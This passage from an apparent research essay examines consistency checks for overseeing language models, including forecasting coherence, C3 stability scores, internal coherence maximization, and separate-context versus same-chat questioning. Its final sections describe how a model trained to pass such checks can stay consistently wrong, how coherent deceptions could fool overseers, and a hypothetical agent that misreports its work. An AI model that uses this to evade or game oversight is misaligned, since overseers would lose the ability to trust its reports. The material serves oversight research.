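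This is consistent with the earlier example, in which lowering two probabilities that added up to 1.1 improved the total score in either case, because the guarantee covers all the linked answers together, not the one the user asked about. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model says a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. The smallest repair moves both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the repair improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was right.

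Training a model for accuracy can also leave contradictions in its answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B after training on forecasting questions with known outcomes. The model's average trading violation fell by 15% on a set of questions about events up to 2028, which Paleka's group had released. The violation fell by 75% for the rule about two events both happening, but rose by 46% for negation, the simplest rule. A better forecaster can therefore do worse on negation, the check that an overseer is most likely to try first.

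Yuan and colleagues used a stronger forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search. For each of 1,587 questions, a model wrote the opposite question and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 answered every question in a separate query. They ran each query ten times, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the incoherence was random.

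Averaging ten independent answers removes nine tenths of the squared error that comes from chance and none of the systematic part. For negation, the squared error fell from 0.0468 to 0.0112 after averaging. If $c$ is the chance part and $s$ the systematic part,

$$c + s = 0.0468, \qquad \frac{c}{10} + s = 0.0112$$

so $c$ is about 0.040, or 85% of the total. For sets of alternatives, the error fell only from 0.224 to 0.176, which makes chance about 24% of it. Even with all the chance variation removed, the probabilities in a set would typically add up to about 0.4 more or less than 1. An overseer who tested this forecaster on negations would mostly detect sampling disagreement, while one who used sets of alternatives would mostly detect systematic difference.

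Each query ran in a separate context with its own web search, so some of the variation between runs may come from different articles. Linked questions may also retrieve different evidence because their wording differs.

Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways to reconcile the forecasts. Their own method trains a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading all the linked questions, forecasts and reasoning. The table gives the change in the Brier score on the original questions and in violations of the rules about sums. Negative numbers are improvements.

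| Method | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes forecasts coherent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model, ten answers to one question instead of linked ones | −8.9% | −58% |

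The methods that removed every violation were among the least accurate, and GPT-5.1 made its forecasts perfectly coherent but less accurate. The trained model did about as well without the penalty for incoherence or when it saw only repeated answers to one question. It lost most of its advantage when it couldn't read the reasoning. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from weighing the evidence in several answers, and little of it from removing contradictions.

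More coherence rules wouldn't solve this problem, because probabilities can pass every possible coherence test and still be terrible, as Andrews notes in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Andrews therefore proposes coherence only as a supplement to other tests and training signals.

When a model scores well on consistency, it also matters how its answers were collected. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested. But it compares the probabilities of different outcomes of one event, and a model that gives these in one context needs only within-context coherence to do well.

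### A neutral sentence before the question

Correlations between forecasters help an overseer choose a model, but not decide which of its answers to trust. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) studied individual questions by putting a neutral sentence on the same general topic before each one and measuring how much the model's answers changed. For example, a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow the sentence "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."

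GPT-4.1 wrote the added sentences, with instructions to neither support nor contradict the answer. Each question received 30 answers without an added sentence and 30 with one, all at temperature 1. Each answer came from a separate context, so none could draw on another. On statistics questions, the added sentences made no consistent difference to the number of correct answers, which suggests that they were neutral overall, though perhaps not in every case.

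Their measure, Cross-Contextual Consistency or C3, compares the two distributions of answers. If $p_a$ is the share of answer $a$ without the sentence and $q_a$ its share with one, then for questions with definite answers

$$\text{C3} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

A score of 1 means the distribution didn't change, and 0 means the model always gave one answer before and always a different one after.

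Wu and colleagues used AUROC to test whether stability predicts correctness. AUROC is the probability that a question the model usually gets right has a higher stability score than one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average AUROC over 16 models. For "repeated sampling", the stability score is how often answers to the unchanged prompt agree, and for "paraphrases", it is how often answers to reworded prompts agree.

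| Task | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| Short biographies (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

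An overseer who trusted the more stable of two such answers would pick the right one 92% of the time on arithmetic but only 60% of the time on statistics, where guessing would give 50%. The models' stated confidence was close to chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on every task, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54.

The task affects the score far more than the choice of method does. C3 beats repeated sampling by 0.02 to 0.08, while C3's score varies by 0.32 across tasks. C3 also does not do better for every model. On SimpleQA, repeated sampling predicted GPT-4.1's correct answers slightly better than C3 did, scoring 0.762 against 0.742.

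### What the measure detects

For a yes-or-no question with probabilities $p$ and $q$ of "yes", the formula reduces to

$$\text{C3} = 1 - (p-q)^2$$

The subtracted term is the systematic part of the disagreement between two wordings, as defined earlier. Sampling disagreement affects the score only through estimation error. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, C3 is 0.99, although separate answers would disagree 46% of the time.

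A model that guesses "yes" half the time, with or without the added sentence, therefore scores 1, the same as a model that is certain. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel, because $q$ is an average over many added sentences. If half of these sentences made the model always say "yes" and the other half made it always say "no", $q$ would be 0.5, and C3 would again be 1 for a model that had started at 0.5.

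The reported scores are hard to reconcile with this formula. Most models have low accuracy on SimpleQA, and C3 differed from accuracy there by only 0.17 on average, so typical C3 scores must have been low. A score well below 0.5 requires a model to strongly favour one answer without the sentence and another with it. A model that doesn't know the answer seems more likely to scatter its guesses, which would give a score close to 1.

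Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version, the rate at which answers with and without the sentence match:

$$\sum_a p_a q_a$$

This measure falls both when guesses scatter and when the added sentence shifts them, so it mixes sampling disagreement with systematic difference. It predicted correctness about as well, with an AUROC of 0.813 on SimpleQA. Repeated sampling without the added sentence reached 0.792. Most of the useful signal on these questions seems to come from the model's uncertainty about the answer, which an overseer can measure by asking the same question again.

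The sentence doesn't need to be on topic. Random text from the web gave an AUROC of 0.801, close to the 0.823 for GPT-4.1's sentences.

### Stable and wrong

Statistics questions show most clearly that stable answers can be wrong. Wu and colleagues averaged accuracy and stability over the 16 models for each question, then split all the questions at the median of each measure. They call a question "biased" if it has low accuracy but high stability. The statistics test had a marked cluster of these questions, which they attribute to misconceptions shared by many models. Asking again, with or without an extra sentence, brings out the same misconception.

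Some models were much easier to check than others. On statistics, C3's AUROC was 0.79 for Llama-3.1-405B but 0.49 for Llama-3.1-8B, no better than chance. Within the Llama and Mistral families, stability was generally a better guide to correctness in larger models. Repeated sampling did almost as well as C3 for Llama-3.1-405B, with an AUROC of 0.78.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the most extreme case. Its C3 scores on statistics differed from its accuracy by 0.82 on average, which suggests its answers were almost always stable and usually marked wrong. Its accuracy would then be below 20% on a four-option test, worse than guessing, so a problem with the format or grading of its answers may be partly responsible. The gap on CommonsenseQA was 0.81. An overseer with only the stability scores would have trusted nearly every answer.

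C3 also misses contradictions between answers to different questions. If Gemini gave the same two Taiwan forecasts every time, whatever sentence came first, both would look stable, even though comparing them would reveal the contradiction.

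## Which form of coherence oversight depends on

The checks in the previous section compare answers that a model gave separately. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) instead puts many answers into one context and searches for the set that fits together best. Training a model on that set can work as well as training it on correct labels. Whether this means an overseer can rely on coherence within a context depends on how ICM uses it.

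### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed ICM for tasks on which people can't supply reliable labels. They start with a base model and a set of claims, such as "this solution to the maths problem is correct", and want to label each one true or false. ICM gives a score to the whole set of labels:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

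Here $D$ is the set of claims $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$, and $D_{-i}$ is the same set without claim $i$. For each claim, the model has all the other labelled claims in its context, and the score rises with the probability it gives to that claim's label. $I(D)$ counts pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule, such as the rule that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the probability term and $I(D)$.

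Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims about which of two acts is more harmless. Two claims compare lying with honesty, once in each direction, and the other two compare cheating on a programming test with writing correct code in the same way. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four ways to label them. One labelling favours honesty and correct code, and each of those verdicts makes the other easier to predict. The reverse labelling, which favours lying and cheating, satisfies the same rule equally well, and only the model's understanding of the word "harmless" counts against it.

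The logical rules mainly prevent a trivial solution. When Wen and colleagues removed them from a task that compares chatbot replies, the search almost always gave every claim the same label, because a uniform pattern is easy for the model to continue.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM begins with about eight claims labelled at random. At each step it picks a claim, labelled or not, and gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labelled claims. If the new label breaks a rule, the algorithm tries the permitted combinations of labels for the two claims involved and keeps the best. It always keeps a change that raises the score, and it sometimes keeps one that lowers it. For a drop of 5, the chance of keeping the change is 61% at the start of the search but only about 2% after 1,000 steps. Early mistakes do limited damage because the algorithm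 can revise old labels. Starting with only wrong labels reduced accuracy moderately.

The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for Llama models trained on labels from different sources. In the last task, the model decides which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
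| Better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The reference labels are the correct ones, except for Alpaca, where they come from individual human annotators. On the gender task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

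They then built a task on which the method had to fail. In each pair of poems, the correct choice was the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Its labels may well have been coherent, since the model has its own standard for judging poems, but that standard had nothing to do with the sun.

A less artificial version of this problem would be hard for an overseer to notice. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no correct labels for the task. They did not test ICM, but they did test a related method that takes less compute and repeatedly relabels claims using its own earlier labels as examples. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two maths solutions at random, most methods lost more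 than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. Labels that track political leaning can be highly coherent, so they would not look wrong to an overseer who had no correct answers to compare them with.

### Why coherent answers might be true

A January 2026 theory tries to explain why labels that predict one another should be accurate at all. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as

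$$\chi = \log_2 p(y_1 \mid x_1) + \log_2 p(y_2 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2) + \dots$$

These are the probabilities of a single chat in which the model answers one question after another, so $\chi$ is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers in the chat. Qiu and colleagues call each question a "context", so "across contexts" means across questions. They assume that the order of the questions makes no difference, but the personality tests showed that this is only roughly true of real models.

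In their example, a model gives probability 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It divides the remaining 0.7 equally among four other combinations: mustard or some other sauce on the burger, with ketchup or some other sauce on the fries. If a user asks only about the burger, mustard has probability 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.3. A chat that always gives an answer with the highest probability will never start with mayonnaise, so it never reaches the most probable pair. A search that can go back and change the first answer does reach it. ICM's success is therefore poor evidence about ordinary conversations, where the first answer stays fixed and shapes the rest.

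ICM's own score differs slightly from $\chi$ because it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. As a result, a few answers that support only one another can score better than answers to which the model assigns a much higher probability. Suppose the mayonnaise pair had probability 0.01 and the other four combinations had 0.2475 each. Either mayonnaise answer would still make the other certain, so the pair would get a perfect score for predictability. Mustard with ketchup would get a worse score, although the model assigns it about 25 times the probability. Qiu and colleagues expect ICM's score and $\chi$ to agree when there are many loosely related questions.

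Their main results connect coherence to accuracy. Suppose someone has checked $N$ of the answers. With probability $1-\delta$, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on the checked ones by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 checked answers and $\delta = 0.05$, a set of answers with $\chi = -50$ has an accuracy within 23 percentage points of the measured figure. With $\chi = -200$, the margin is 45 points. For a given number of checks, more coherent answers have a smaller margin. The best guarantee comes from measuring coherence with the model that best approximates the distribution of true answers, and Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation anyone can get.

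An overseer has no checked answers, so $N$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that the checking has in effect already happened because the model learned from a vast amount of mostly sensible text. They caution that their optimality result concerns a worst-case lower bound, and that they haven't compared their approach with other ways of preventing overfitting. Even in theory, the search may settle on coherent but false answers if the true answers are no more coherent, by the model's own measure, than its average set of answers.

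### From one context to many

During the search, ICM relies on within-context coherence, because the model predicts each label with the other labels in its context. After fine-tuning, however, the model gets each new claim without any labelled claims, so any agreement between its answers must come from the weights.

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on those new claims but not whether the answers agreed with each other. High accuracy still limits disagreement, because when two answers can't both be right, at least one is wrong. An error rate of 9.1%, as on TruthfulQA, therefore allows contradictions in at most about 18% of pairs of claims. The 32% error rate on Alpaca allows them in up to 64% of pairs.

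A larger-scale variant, used for the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, moves even the search out of the context window. The algorithm divides the claims into groups, trains a model on all but one group, and has it relabel the remaining group one claim at a time. The other labels now influence each prediction through the model's weights, so the labels that remain are ones the model can reproduce across separate contexts.

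*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) comes closest to testing whether coherence carries over from one form to the other. The study used ICM to label survey questions as a particular group would answer them, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one US party, then put the labelled questions into the prompt as examples. The examples worked about as well as real survey answers for predicting the group's views on new questions. Examples with equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse on both survey datasets.

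They also took survey questions with two mutually exclusive options and asked the model about each option in a separate query. The model's two answers were consistent more often when the prompt contained ICM's examples than when it contained real survey answers or no examples. So a coherent set of examples can make separate answers more coherent. But these queries all contained the same examples, unlike new chats opened by two different users.

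In all of these experiments, researchers use coherence to produce better answers and judge the results against correct labels or survey data. An overseer who uses coherence as evidence has no such data, so they need a check that would give a different result if the answers were bad.

### Why a follow-up in the same chat reveals less

The case for separate contexts can be put as a short argument:

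1. A check is informative only to the extent that a model with unreliable answers is more likely to fail it than a model with reliable ones.
2. When an earlier answer is in the context, even a model with unreliable answers will often avoid contradicting it.
3. So an overseer who asks a linked question in the same chat usually learns less about the model's reliability than one who asks it in a fresh context.

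The earlier example, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 for "yes" and a 98% chance of repeating the first answer within a chat, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an overseer gets a first answer and then asks five follow-ups in the same chat. The chance that at least one contradicts the first answer is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 10\%$$

If the overseer instead asks both wordings in separate contexts, the two answers disagree 46% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five such pairs disagrees is

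$$1 - 0.54^5 \approx 95\%$$

Five pairs contain ten answers, while the chat contained only six. But six answers given separately, three to each wording, would still include both a "yes" and a "no" about 92% of the time.

The table adds two models for comparison. One answers "yes" to both wordings with probability 0.7, and the other is settled and answers "yes" to both with probability 0.99. All three models repeat an earlier answer 98% of the time.

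| Model's probability of "yes" | Contradiction in five same-chat follow-ups | Contradiction in five separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 10% | 93% |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 10% | 10% |

The same-chat test can't distinguish these models. An overseer who starts out thinking the settled model and the 0.7/0.6 model equally likely should still think so after five follow-ups without a contradiction. After five separate pairs without a contradiction, the overseer should be about 95% sure of having the settled one.

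The 98% is an assumption, and the argument weakens if real models hold on to their answers less firmly. The commercial models Huang and Zhang tested still switched away from an earlier minority answer at 37% to 53% of the usual rate. If every follow-up in the example worked at 53% of the normal rate, five of them would expose a contradiction about 74% of the time, compared with 60% of the time at 37% of the normal rate. Those experiments repeated a single question once, so they are only a rough guide to a series of differently worded follow-ups. They suggest that a same-chat check may be weaker than a separate one but still have some value.

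The second premise also has exceptions. Armstrong's planted answers often pushed the next answer in the opposite direction, so an earlier answer can create a contradiction as well as hide one. Either way, the later answer partly reflects the earlier one and is a worse guide to what the model would have answered without it.

A contradiction within one chat deserves attention because the model still had its earlier answer in context. In Yamin and colleagues' decision tests, some small models stated a low risk and then acted as if it were high. They failed to stay consistent with an answer in their context, which is easier than agreeing with one they can't access.

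So of the two overseers who asked Gemini about Taiwan, the one who used separate chats learned more about whether to trust the 35%.

### What separate pairs can't distinguish

Answers in separate pairs contradict each other almost as often for the 0.7/0.7 model as for the 0.7/0.6 model, even though the wording has no effect on the 0.7/0.7 model. A contradiction therefore shows that the model's answers vary by chance, that they depend on the wording, or both. The cause hardly matters to a user deciding whether to trust one answer, since a model that answers "no" 30% of the time is unreliable either way. It matters to a developer, because averaging repeated answers fixes only the chance variation.

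To detect the gap of 0.1 itself, an overseer has to estimate both probabilities. Take a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap and finds this gap 80% of the time. The number of answers it needs for each wording is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big]}{(p-q)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.45}{0.01} \approx 353$$

With the 180 answers mentioned earlier, the expected gap would be two standard errors, but a test would still miss it about half the time. Larger gaps need far fewer answers to detect. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, about 40 answers per wording are enough.

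Follow-ups can't replace these samples. In the example, the second answer depends only on the first, so an overseer could run a million such chats and still not find the 0.6.

### Errors that every context shares

One objection is that separate contexts aren't independent, because they share the same weights. If training has taught the model a misconception, the model will repeat it in every chat. The settled model in the table produces the same results whether "yes" is right or wrong.

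Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a pattern that fits this worry. They asked each of ten models to produce something with a given property, then asked it in a new prompt whether the result had that property. In one test, a model writes an example of the sunk cost fallacy and later judges whether the example is valid. In another, it edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to answer the edited question. The second prompt contains the model's output but not the instruction that produced it, so the tests mostly measure coherence across contexts, since the model has to apply the same concept again without a record of what it intended.

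Agreement varied widely across 12 such tests and 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, models averaged 0.89 on recognizing their own valid examples and 0.40 on the "none of the above" test.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that other language models had made and physicians had confirmed as errors. The models that agreed with themselves more reproduced more of the mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on medical exam questions. The estimated effect is moderate. Raising a model's agreement score from 0.6 to 0.8 would multiply its odds of reproducing a mistake by about 1.25, which would raise a 30% rate to 35%.

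The evidence for this relationship is limited. It comes from comparing only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. Much of the effect depended on one of the 12 tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and must later recognize that the reasoning is incomplete. In that test and the other three about reasoning, the consistent reply is always "yes". A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would therefore look consistent, and might also repeat other people's mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

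The study also didn't have the models review their own medical mistakes, so it doesn't directly show that consistent models miss more of them. It does show why choosing a model for self-review on the grounds that it agrees with itself would be risky. A model that omits an urgent warning because it doesn't think it's necessary will probably approve the omission when it checks the advice.

This objection limits what an overseer can conclude from separate answers, but it is no reason to prefer answers from one chat, which come from the same weights and also share the chat's text. To find an error that the model makes in every context, an overseer needs something that doesn't depend on the same misconception, such as an outside fact or a linked question that the misconception leads the model to answer inconsistently. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite work showing that leading models often make the same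 mistakes, so a second model may help less than hoped.

### Contexts that ought to differ

Another objection is that answers from different contexts may differ for good reasons. For example, a model that predicts the views of Mahbub and colleagues' groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, should often give opposite answers to the same survey question. An overseer who pooled those answers would find many contradictions.

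Treating all such differences as faults can do harm. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 science questions and four emotional ones, then repeatedly regenerate each answer with the other answers in view. Over 2,048 rounds, the science answers drifted toward the style of the emotional ones, which made the answers more alike but less useful to someone asking about science. The model came to describe photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

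The objection applies more to careless comparisons than to separate contexts. Contexts can be separate and still contain the same information. Mahbub and colleagues kept the group and the examples fixed when they asked about the two options, so only the option could justify a different answer. An overseer can do the same by changing only the linked question. This isn't possible when the contexts come from real users with different histories, so comparing them will sometimes be inconclusive.

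### Agents that work in one long context

Much of what people now want to oversee happens inside a single long context. An agent that repairs software may spend hours reading files, writing a plan, changing code and running tests, all in one transcript. If the agent writes that it will back up a database before altering it, then alters it without a backup, that contradiction matters regardless of what the agent would have done in another session.

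Within-context coherence is the right thing to measure when an overseer wants to know what a particular agent will do next. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiments suggest that the overseer should question the agent with its transcript still in context.

But an agent's statements about its own work raise the old problem again. If it has written "all tests pass" and the overseer asks in the same session whether the code works, the earlier claim is in view and may influence the reply. Two kinds of separate query would help here. The overseer can copy the transcript at one point and put each linked question to a different copy. With $h$ for the transcript, the answers are then draws from

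$$y_1 \sim p(\cdot \mid h, x_1), \qquad y_2 \sim p(\cdot \mid h, x_2)$$

Both answers reflect everything the agent has read and done, but the agent gives each without seeing the other. They still share any mistakes already in $h$. To look for those mistakes, the overseer can give the finished code to a fresh instance that can't see the agent's claims about it, which is close to how Mancoridis and Hitzig set up their tests. The fresh instance may lack information the agent had good reason to rely on, so a disagreement between them is a reason to investigate but doesn't show which is right.

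### Training against contradictions

The last objection is that if overseers rely on consistency checks, developers will have a reason to train models to pass them, and a model can learn to pass without becoming more accurate.

Suppose training raises the probability that the model in the example answers "yes" from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.99 for both wordings. This is a large improvement if "yes" is correct, but if "no" is correct, the model goes from being right 30% to 40% of the time to being right 1% of the time. In either case, two separate answers now disagree only about 2% of the time, so the check gives the overseer almost no warning. Yamin and colleagues trained for coherent decisions without using the true outcomes, so their method does not rule out making a model consistently wrong.

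Qiu and colleagues discuss related dangers in their own method. If the model used to measure coherence differs slightly from what people want, the damage to accuracy should be small, but the damage to qualities such as readability could be arbitrarily large. Accuracy could also fall sharply if the search covers a narrow subject about which the model learned little in training. They recommend stopping the search early. In their test of a small Llama model on maths problems, accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, while accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46%. Part of that gap is luck, since the best of 40 noisy measurements will always look good. Stopping at the best round would also require the correct answers, because they are needed to identify it.

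Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic about deception. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to sets of related maths problems, and others meant to be wrong but convincing. When a very small model judged the solutions directly, it rated the deceptive ones as more probable. When they instead measured how much the solutions in each set helped to predict one another, the honest sets scored higher. They conclude that being jointly plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because GPT-5 was told to deceive but had not been trained to make its deceptions fit together. Qiu and colleagues also accept that a search for coherence can end in a coherent falsehood.

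It is probably harder for a model to keep a falsehood consistent across many separate answers than within one chat, where it can consult what it has already written. An overseer can make this harder still by keeping some logical rules out of training and using them only for checks. In Paleka and colleagues' experiments, making forecasts more consistent under some rules didn't reliably make them more consistent under others, so rules kept out of training may still expose problems that the trained rules no longer reveal. Once developers train on the held-out rules too, the overseer has to find new ones.
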